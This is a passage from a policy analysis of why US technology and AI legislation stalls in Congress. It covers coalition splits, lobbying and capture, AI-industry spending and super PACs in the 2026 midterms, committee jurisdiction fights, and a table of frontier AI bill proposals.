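The advocate could prevent this by voting against the amendment, but would then have to explain to voters why they shouldn't be able to sue, so the method works best with issues that voters easily understand and care about. In the best-known case, from 1956, Representative Adam Clayton Powell of New York proposed that only states complying with the Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation should receive federal money to build schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the bill. Scholars have disputed whether the bill would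 otherwise have passed, but party leaders' private vote counts, found later, suggest it would have.

Clear cases of an amendment killing a bill are rare. Finocchiaro and Jenkins identified 134 measures that the House defeated on final passage between 1953 and 2004. The House had amended 26 of them by recorded vote, and an amendment probably killed only five of those. But Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge that leaders may keep a bill off the floor because they expect a fatal amendment, and those cases wouldn't appear in the data. Leaders never brought AICOA or ADPPA to a vote, so counting amendments can't show whether fear of one helped keep them off the floor.

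House leaders can protect a bill by barring amendments, which is much harder in the Senate. Even without an amendment, opponents can split a bill's supporters by drawing attention to a clause that already divides them, as happened with AICOA in the dispute over content moderation.

### How mixed coalitions survive

Sponsors can drop the clause that divides their supporters, but only if the rest of the bill still offers something to each side. If the sponsor in the example drops preemption, the 30 senators who wanted it have no reason to vote yes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was easier to agree on because few of its supporters were counting on it to override state law. The GENIUS Act's sponsors couldn't leave out state regulation, so they divided oversight between state and federal regulators by the size of the issuer.

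Another method is the side payment, which gives a reluctant legislator or group something valuable outside the disputed clause, such as money for a local project or a vote on another bill. Large packages make such trades easier. According to the Niskanen Center, trade, immigration and housing bills have become law more often as part of other legislation than on their own over the past 30 years.

Side payments work best when a bill is only a few votes short. The compromise with 56 votes needs four more, while the one with 35 needs 25, and few sponsors can offer enough to win that many. A trade can also unsettle existing supporters, as the White House's offer on KOSA unsettled child safety groups. Crosson's account suggests such trades are becoming harder. Groups that once cared strongly only about their own issue could bargain over everything else, but a group that has taken its party's side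 on many issues has fewer it can concede.

Sponsors can also postpone a dispute. In the 2018 immigration debate, the bipartisan plan included a disputed date that affected which immigrants the government would deport first. According to the Congressional Record (2018), Susan Collins of Maine promised to change the date in conference if the Senate adopted the plan, and Angus King and Mike Rounds backed her. The plan still got only 54 votes. Sponsors can keep such a promise only if they have enough influence later.

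Vague wording does the same thing more formally. If a bill requires "reasonable" safeguards and tells an agency to define them, both sides can vote for it as long as each expects to win the argument at the agency, though at least one will be disappointed. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) covers comments that groups signed jointly on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different types of organization, but not from coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. A business group that accepts vague wording therefore can't assume its resources will win the later argument. Neither side can know which party will run the agency, either, which is why both conservatives and civil liberties groups distrusted the duty of care in KOSA.

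Preemption is especially hard to leave vague. Companies need to know which state laws still apply when the federal law takes effect, and lawyers on both sides already know how courts interpret phrases such as "relates to" and "covered by". Congress could let an agency decide which state laws stay in force, but both blocs would then be betting on who appoints its leaders. Supporters of frontier AI legislation also have a wide range of aims. Many could probably accept an agency deciding how companies must test their models, but they would find it much harder to let the same agency decide whether their own state's AI law stays in force.

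## How much of the outcome does company lobbying explain?

A divided coalition can stall a bill on its own, but companies also lobbied heavily against several of the bills that stalled. Four of the eleven bills compared earlier faced opposition from most of the largest platforms, or from the platforms that would have borne the cost, and all four failed. Lobbying may have killed them, or the companies may have opposed bills that would have died anyway.

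### Blocking, weakening and capture

Companies can block a bill, weaken it, or shape it so that it helps them and hurts their rivals. Blocking is the easiest, because a company needs only one ally at one of the points where a bill can die, such as a committee chair who never schedules a markup.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly give information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying support. Suppose a senator dislikes the imaginary Feed Choice Act but has only one aide for technology, who also covers trade and health. A social media company's lobbyist gives the aide a legal memo, two draft amendments and a list of undecided colleagues. The senator's opinion hasn't changed, but fighting the act now takes less of the office's time, so the senator fights it harder.

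This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be wasteful if their main aim were to change minds. It also means that a company's donations to a senator who votes its way are weak evidence that the money changed the vote.

Weakening a bill works in much the same way, except that the ally changes the text. Voters are less likely to notice a new standard of proof than a vote against a popular bill. The Senate committee lowered the standard of proof for companies in the Open App Markets Act before reporting it, and the Internet Association endorsed FOSTA only after its sponsors had narrowed a definition. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) alleges that Meta tried to add a clause to KOSA giving the industry immunity from child safety and privacy claims. Issue One campaigns against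 money in politics and gives no evidence for the charge there. If the charge is true, Meta wanted a bill that would have left it better off than no law.

That would have been close to capture, in which an industry shapes the law or regulator that governs it to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that governments can give an industry things it can't easily get for itself, such as control over who may enter the market. Each company gains a lot, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. Stigler's evidence included state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones. Limits tended to be lower where railroads hauled freight short distances, because trucks competed with them most on short routes.

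Of the tech laws compared earlier, the GENIUS Act fits Stigler's account best, because stablecoin issuers wanted it. But an industry can want a law that also protects the public, so its support doesn't prove capture. Better evidence would be a provision that serves the industry at someone else's expense, such as a rule that only established companies can meet.

### What a study of 98 issues found

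*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the side with more resources usually wins. The researchers chose lobbyists at random from disclosure reports and asked what each had been working on, which gave them 98 issues, some famous and many obscure. Leech, who co-wrote the book, and Pfaff describe it as the largest study of its kind and the only one to use randomly selected issues.

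The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides between 1999 and 2002, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. They identified 2,221 major players and recorded their resources, such as corporate sales, numbers of lobbyists and campaign contributions. They grouped the players on each issue into sides by the outcome they wanted, then followed the issues for four years to see who won.

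Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Existing policy had a very large advantage over any proposal to change it, but when advocates succeeded, the change was usually substantial.

Money could still matter despite these findings. Existing policy reflects past contests, and if wealthy groups won many of those, they now only need to prevent change. The method also measures each side's total resources, which can hide the influence of a few members. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two sides' total spending tends to cancel out, while the positions of a small top tier of groups still influence which policies the government adopts. If so, it matters a good deal whether the top tier is united. The largest platforms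 were mostly united against AICOA, but large technology companies disagree about AI safety law.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) suggests that business influence also depends on how much attention voters pay. Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid little attention. On such issues, politicians depend on business for expertise and gain little by opposing it. When the public starts to care, politicians have more to gain from opposing business, and it loses much of its advantage.

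The tech bills fit this only partly. Child safety and sexual deepfakes were loud issues, and KOSA passed the Senate easily over the objections of most large platforms, but it never got a House vote. Voters can care a lot about an issue without paying attention to the scheduling decision that kills a bill, so companies may keep their advantage at that stage even when the issue is loud.

AICOA fits less well with the idea that companies do best when the public isn't paying attention, because the bill's opponents drew attention to it by spending heavily on ads. They may have thought they were losing while the public wasn't watching, or they may have wanted voters to think about Amazon Prime instead of self-preferencing.

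### Could spending have decided the tech bills?

Company spending was decisive only if the bill was otherwise on course to become law and the spending changed a vote or scheduling decision that the bill needed.

The first condition limits how much lobbying can explain. The highest estimate of the chance that a bill reported by a committee in the 117th Congress would become law is 39 percent. If bills like AICOA would have had that chance with nobody lobbying against them, 61 percent would have failed anyway, so lobbying could explain at most 39 percent of the failures. The chance that all four opposed bills would have failed without that lobbying is about 14 percent, assuming their outcomes were independent.

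The four bills may have had better prospects than that, since KOSA had far more support than most reported bills. If each had a 60 percent chance of becoming law without lobbying, all four would fail less than 3 percent of the time, and company opposition would seem a much more likely cause. The four failures don't show which estimate is right.

The companies' campaign against AICOA probably helped delay a vote, but the split over content moderation and the reluctance of House leaders would have existed without it. Lobbying also explains little about the failure of the 2022 privacy bill, since companies disagreed about it and the Democrats who stopped it had their own reasons.

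The case that lobbying stalled the bill is stronger for the Open App Markets Act, whose supporters did not publicly disagree over the text and whose main opponents were two of the richest companies in the world. KOSA is harder to judge. Platforms may well have encouraged the House Republican leaders who blocked it, but if Hall and Deardorff are right, the lobbyists would have been helping members who already worried about free speech.

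The TikTok law shows that heavy lobbying doesn't always stop a bill. ByteDance spent a record $10.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, a summary of figures from Issue One. Congress passed the law that year anyway. ByteDance had few allies in Congress, and House leaders wanted the bill to pass.

Comparing spending with results can overstate or understate the effect of lobbying. Companies spend most on the bills that threaten them most, and these often have a real chance of passing. Heavy spending could therefore substantially reduce a bill's chances even if the bill still did better than one that companies ignored. Stronger evidence would be a senator withdrawing support for an unchanged bill after meeting lobbyists, or a leader's private notes on why a bill never got a vote. The public record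 contains little of either. It contains much more evidence that companies' objections led to edits, so lobbying probably explains why bills are weakened better than it explains why they fail.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The companies' totals below also include lobbying on trade, privacy, antitrust and other issues.

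| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | nearly $6 million |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | $8.3 million | $1.9 million |
| Nvidia | almost $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million | $1.2 million |

The 2026 figures come from Issue One. ByteDance's includes TikTok's new American joint venture. The 2025 figures come from Particle.news, except Anthropic's, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One also reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $5.3 million in the 2026 quarter and Microsoft about $3 million.

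Meta spent almost twice as much in that quarter as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, though a little less than its own average for 2025. Anthropic spent about two and a half times its 2025 average. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, 61 percent more than a year before. POGO's totals run higher than Issue One's for the same companies, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

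None of these sums measures pressure against regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, and the company supports binding rules for frontier AI developers. Adding its spending to Meta's would combine money spent on opposite sides of some disputes.

### The super PACs

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in the 2026 midterms.

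Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, and it has one arm for each party. By April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

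Four people gave about $75 million of the $75.5 million that the main committee had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit at $40 million. Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), though a gift for other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief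 executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Gage, who used a different tracker, counted $72.3 million, of which industry groups spent $27.9 million. The other $44.4 million came from Public First and its allies and from populist groups, which object mainly to the power of AI companies and draw on unions and Democratic donors. Groups that wanted tougher treatment of the industry therefore outspent industry groups by about 60 percent.

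The most expensive fight was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future, which disliked the law, may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned for AI safety rules. Other legislators could conclude that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in attack ads and even more money in support.

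Leading the Future then spent mostly on safe seats, where a high win rate is easy to achieve. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains the same strategy at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

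In November, Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Gage counts two more competitive races, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and the network's candidates lost both. Gage's count leaves out Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom the network supported. He won by about five points, while Public First spent more than $850,000 on his Republican opponent.

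The Democrats Public First backed won in the main races Gage lists, and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says that safety PACs "won big", but that is fair only for the Democrats they backed. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so party explains these results better than AI money does.

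Super PACs may influence Congress more by making lawmakers fear the next election than by winning elections. Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his Senate seat in 2024, and Congress passed the GENIUS Act the following year. This is the best recent evidence that super PAC money influences Congress, though the law might have passed without it. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, but he won. White and Hashim expect lawmakers to fear industry money less as a result. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will be back in 2028, so the effect may not last.

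### Do AI companies want rules that shut out competitors?

Opponents of AI regulation argue that it protects the companies it is meant to restrain. Gage attributes this belief to Leading the Future's backers. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The argument is that safety rules can leave the largest developers better off, even though the rules cost them money, by keeping smaller rivals out of the market. A company of any size must pay people to test models, write plans and report incidents, and these fixed costs weigh less on a large company than on a small one. A licence would be a stronger barrier, because a regulator could refuse to grant it. The best single piece of evidence for this argument is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee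 in 2023 that he recommended licensing the most capable models.

Supporters of regulation reply that size thresholds exempt small firms. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies its main requirements to developers that use more than a set amount of computing power in training and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. If complying with such a law cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.05 percent of its revenue, one with $600 million would pay 1.7 percent, and one with $400 million would pay nothing. The burden relative to revenue would be heaviest for a challenger just above the threshold, though the cost would probably still be small compared with that of training a frontier model.

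Thresholds that exempt small companies address the direct burden on startups better than they address two other concerns. If a large developer stopped releasing models that others can download and adapt, because the law made it liable for them, small companies that build on those models would suffer despite their exemption. Rules can also shift the balance among the large companies. A requirement to publish safety tests adds the least work for a company that already publishes them, so Anthropic could gain on Meta even if the law exempted every startup. That possible gain doesn't show that Anthropic's concern about safety is insincere, or that the rule is a bad one.

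The divisions among companies count against the broader charge, because most leading developers would probably want safety rules if those rules were a good way to shut out rivals. OpenAI's president helped pay for the network that opposes strict rules, and Meta started its own super PAC in 2025 to fight state AI laws. Employees don't always agree with their leaders either. Gage reports that a group allied with Public First draws on staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

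On balance, the charge is weak against disclosure duties with high thresholds and stronger against rules that require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Requiring approval gives the government control over entry, which is much closer to what Stigler described.

Weak rules can also be a form of capture. A federal law that overrode state AI laws and put little in their place would benefit the industry at the expense of the people those laws protect, without keeping any competitor out. Leading the Future's donors want a national rulebook that overrides state laws, so the question of capture applies to them as much as to Anthropic. They also face the problem that Baumgartner and colleagues identified, because state AI laws stay in force until Congress overrides them, whereas companies that fought the platform bills could win if Congress did nothing.

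## How do committee chairs and party leaders decide which bills advance?

A company that wants to block a bill needs a committee chair or party leader who will keep it off the schedule. Chairs and leaders often have their own reasons to do this. Political scientists call the power to decide what a chamber votes on "agenda control" and disagree about how much it matters.

### The majority party and the 60th senator

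In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that members of the majority party let their leaders and committee chairs control the schedule because each member does better at elections when the party's label is popular. In return, members expect them to block any bill that most of the party opposes. A party is "rolled" when a bill passes despite the opposition of most of its members. Cox and McCubbins found that the majority party in the House has very rarely been rolled on final passage since the late nineteenth century, while the minority party has been rolled often.

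Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains lawmaking without party leaders. If the 100 senators are ranked from most to least supportive of a bill, the 60th decides whether cloture succeeds. If the president vetoes the bill, the 67th senator and the 290th representative decide whether Congress overrides the veto. In this account, a bill that satisfies these members becomes law, whoever runs the committees. Krehbiel later argued that the scarcity of rolls, in which a bill passes against the votes of most of the majority party, doesn't prove that leaders are powerful. A bill can't pass the House without the member in the middle, who nearly always belongs to the majority party, so most of that party would usually be on the winning side even if its leaders did nothing.

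*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats from January. If 120 of those 259 Democrats and 150 Republicans supported the Feed Choice Act, it would have 270 votes, so Krehbiel would expect the House to pass it. Cox and McCubbins would expect the Speaker never to schedule it, because 139 Democrats, a majority of the party, would oppose it.

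If every Democrat supported an AI bill and most Republicans opposed it, Cox and McCubbins would expect the House to vote on it. Krehbiel would focus on the Senate, where the bill would need votes from the four Republicans most sympathetic to it. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

The evidence from tech bills is mixed. AICOA fits Krehbiel's theory better. Most Senate Democrats supported it, so a vote would not have rolled the party (passed a bill that most of its members opposed), and Schumer probably couldn't find 60 senators to advance it. KOSA fits Krehbiel's theory badly, because House leaders stopped it even though the Senate had passed it 91 to 3 and President Biden supported it. Cox and McCubbins's theory can explain that only if most House Republicans opposed the bill, which is unknown because the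 House never voted on it.

The 2022 privacy bill fits neither account well. It probably had the votes to pass the House, and most House Democrats probably supported it. But Pelosi sided with the objectors from California, which had the largest state delegation in her party. A leader may avoid a vote that splits the party, even if most of the party would win it, because the losing members will hold it against the leader.

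Speakers sometimes risk allowing a vote on a bill that most of their party opposes. In April 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson allowed a vote on aid to Ukraine, which passed with 101 Republicans in favour and 112 against. Within three weeks Marjorie Taylor Greene, a fellow Republican, forced a vote on removing Johnson, who survived with the help of Democrats. The TikTok law went to the Senate in the same package as the aid, so its supporters benefited from a decision Johnson had made for reasons that had little to do with TikTok.

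Krehbiel is probably right that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, where leaders can't do much without them. But a bill with those votes can still fail if the House Speaker chooses not to bring it to a vote.

### Who owns AI?

Committee chairs also have reason to hold bills back to keep control of a subject. David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) describes how committees gain control of new subjects. The House and Senate rules list each committee's subjects in broad terms, so parliamentarians rely heavily on precedent when deciding where to send a bill. A committee that handles the first bill on a new subject has a better claim to the next one. A chair who lets another committee write the first major AI law could lose the subject for years, and the hearings, press coverage and donations that come with it.

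No committee has a clear claim to AI. The table shows where the parts of a broad AI law would probably go.

| Part of the law | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, consumer protection, child safety | Commerce | Energy and Commerce; Science |
| Liability, copyright, competition, new crimes | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure, the government's own use of AI | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security; Oversight |
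| Theft of models by foreign spies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Military AI, and the annual defence bill | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Exports of AI chips | Banking | Foreign Affairs |

If a bill requires developers to have their models tested, pay for harm and report thefts, the Speaker can send parts of it to three or four committees. The Senate normally sends a whole bill to the committee with the largest claim to it, but other chairs with a claim can object on the floor or write their own bills. Sponsors therefore often draft a bill to suit their own committee.

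In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Judiciary subcommittee, proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced AI. Two months later John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, both on the Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that relied on the Commerce Department and its standards agency. Both pairs were bipartisan, but they disagreed about how strict the law should be, and each gave the leading role to the kind of agency its own committee knew best. Child safety bills are similarly divided, with KOSA in Commerce and the STOP CSAM and DEFIANCE Acts in Judiciary.

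House Democrats are heading for the same problem. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts will push bills on independent testing and company liability. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the Science Committee, says Democrats will develop "responsible regulations for AI". Frank Pallone will probably chair Energy and Commerce, which Axios' *The House Dems you need to know* (2026) lists among the six most powerful House committees.

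Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a party commission on AI in December 2025 and made both Lofgren and Pallone honorary co-chairs because of their committee posts, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025), from Representative Lofgren's office. This avoided a dispute between them for a year in which Democrats couldn't schedule a markup anyway. As Speaker, Jeffries will have to decide whose bill goes first.

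The disagreement is about policy as well as territory. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one camp of Democrats that wants to compromise with Republicans and another that wants sweeping rules. It also reports that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. A leader who wants to avoid a split in the party can simply let each committee keep working on its own version.

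Hearings cause much less trouble than bills, because several committees can investigate the same company without agreeing on anything. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promised inquiries into AI companies, chip sales, data centres, surveillance and more. But chairs and leaders still compete over who asks the questions. On November 30, House Republicans dropped the Intelligence Committee from a closed-door session with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while members of Foreign Affairs and a select committee on China kept their places (*House Intel Removed From Jensen Huang Hearing*, Political Wire, 2026). Democratic sources said their party had no part in the decision (*House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*, Solender and Curi, 2026).

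### Schumer's forums

Schumer tried to work around committee boundaries in 2023, when he was majority leader. In June he announced a framework for AI legislation and began work with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. From September to December they held nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first.

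In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, and left the committees to write laws on most other subjects. Congress did not approve the money that year.

The main criticism of the forums is that they took up time in which Congress might have legislated and gave companies private access to senators. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold the meetings in public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they say that the Senate never released a full record of the discussions and that the roadmap contained little about safeguards. They believe the secrecy helped kill AI bills because neither the press nor the public understood what was at stake.

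The timing supports part of this. Almost 11 months of a 24-month Congress passed between Schumer's announcement and the roadmap. The Senate Commerce Committee didn't vote on its main AI bills until the end of July 2024, which left five months of the Congress, with an election in the middle.

But the forums didn't stop committees from acting, and Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings throughout 2023. Maria Cantwell, who chaired Commerce, later said that seven AI bills had cleared her committee and then "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the new Congress, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. Secrecy is a poor explanation for their failure, because they had gone through a public markup. They died at the stage where Schumer controlled the schedule and any senator could object to a quick vote. Schumer blamed Republicans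 for walking away from negotiations.

Schumer's defenders reply that the forums built knowledge and consensus. They plausibly built knowledge, since few senators had worked on AI before 2023 and more than 60 came to the first meeting. The consensus was weaker, because four senators from both parties had agreed that the government should spend more on research, which few opposed, but not on what companies must do.

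### A new committee for AI?

By late 2026 several Democrats thought the Senate needed a new body for AI. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported on September 29 that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate policy. Ruben Gallego of Arizona also asked Senate leaders for one. His office said it should cover subjects including national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and energy, which together involve most of the Senate's existing committees.

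A chamber creates a select committee for a particular purpose, usually for a limited time. Most select committees can hold hearings and publish reports but can't send a bill to the floor. The House can create one by majority vote, so Jeffries could have one within days. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster the resolution that creates a committee, so Schumer would probably need votes from at least four Republicans. A joint committee, which has members from both chambers, would need approval from both.

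The idea became part of a leadership contest on November 12, when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would challenge Schumer for majority leader. A week later, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for their plans on AI. His letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) asked for independent evaluation of AI models and clear accountability rules, and said the Senate should consider a select committee that "could complement the work of our other relevant committees". The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to get safeguards in place quickly.

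Chris Van Hollen promised to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, set up a joint committee and strengthen oversight by the existing committees, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He also said AICOA deserved full consideration by the Senate. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had argued for a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* because it saw danger in AI systems that automate AI research.

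Van Hollen also wanted to change Senate procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies would not stall indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). A majority leader who made this change would give up some of the power that Cox and McCubbins describe, including the power to spare colleagues an awkward vote, which Schumer used on AICOA.

Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation". Schumer hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee. The chairs have good reason to prefer his approach because it leaves their jurisdictions intact. In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited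 by Lau and colleagues.

Republicans may not cooperate either. Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce until January, released a statement during the committee's markup in the summer of 2024 titled *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. Cruz objects to the regulation itself, so sending a bill to a different committee would not resolve his objection.

On December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader by 38 votes to 12, according to Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026), which cites NBC News. It was their first contested leadership election in more than 30 years.

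Schumer's win is weak evidence that Democratic senators oppose Van Hollen's AI plan. The ballot was secret, and MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) describes a contest mostly about age, messaging and who deserved credit for the midterms. Some senators held back their support while they negotiated for committee seats or leadership posts. Schumer therefore starts the new Congress owing something to colleagues who care a great deal about committees, which makes him less likely to take AI legislation away from the committee chairs.

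### Did earlier select committees speed things up?

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 is the best evidence that creating a new committee can help pass a bill. The proposed department would absorb agencies that about a dozen House committees oversaw, so each chair stood to lose some authority. In June, the House created a select committee of nine members under Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader. The standing committees sent in recommendations, and Armey's panel decided which to accept and wrote the bill. President George W. Bush signed the final version in November. But Congress began this work less than a year after the September 11 attacks, and the president and the leaders of both parties wanted a law.

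Pelosi's select committee on climate change, created in 2007, had no power to report bills. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired Energy and Commerce, had called such panels as useful as "feathers on a fish" and insisted on keeping control of legislation himself. The House passed a major climate bill in 2009, but only after House Democrats voted to replace Dingell as chair with Henry Waxman of California. Waxman wrote the bill with Ed Markey, who led the select committee, and they moved it through Energy and Commerce. Replacing the chair seems to have done more to advance the bill than creating the select committee, though the bill later died in the Senate.

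A committee with strong powers can still fail to produce a bill. In 2011 Congress set up a joint committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to reduce the deficit. Both chambers had promised to vote on its plan without amendments or a filibuster, but the members never agreed on one.

The House Select Committee on China, created in 2023, is the select committee most relevant to technology. Its chair and its senior Democrat sponsored the TikTok bill, but the committee couldn't report it, so they needed the approval of Energy and Commerce. That approval came two days after they introduced the bill. The sponsors had already done much of the drafting needed to reach a text both parties could accept, and the chair of Energy and Commerce, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, wanted it to pass. The select committee was still at work in June 2026, when its chair was writing to the Pentagon and cosponsoring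 other members' bills. Most select committees spend most of their time on this kind of work.

A panel like the one Hickenlooper described would probably resemble the China committee more than Armey's. It could help if it produced a text that the chairs of Commerce and Judiciary were willing to adopt. If they refused, the panel would need the power to report its own bill, and Schumer would have to ask for that power over the objections of the chairs who are now writing his agenda with him.

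## What has Congress tried on frontier AI, and how far did it get?

The chairs writing that agenda can draw on more than a dozen earlier proposals to regulate frontier AI developers. Neither chamber has voted on any of them. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by August 3.

The table lists the main proposals in order. Several identify a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

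| Proposal and sponsors | Who is covered | Main duty | Government's power | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework, Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) | Makers of the most capable general models and of AI for high-risk uses | Get a licence, test models, report incidents | Refuse a licence | Outline, never a bill |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, Thune and Klobuchar (2023) | Organisations that use AI in critical settings | Assess risks and certify their own compliance | Fine violators | Committee approval, July 2024 |
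| AI Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Take part in government testing | Fine those that don't | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan (June 2026) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan, hire a licensed verifier, report incidents | Fine violators | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, same sponsors (July 2026) | Mainly developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | Similar, but only the largest need a verifier | Suspend a dangerous model | Introduced |
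| Unpublished Senate draft, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (September 2026) | Developers of the most capable models | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | Block a release | In negotiation |
| Kill switch bill, Lieu and Moran | Developers of powerful frontier models | Build in a kill switch | Order a shutdown | Introduced |
| AI Emergency Button Act, Kennedy (September 2026) | AI companies | Build in a kill switch | None over the switch | One senator blocked passage |
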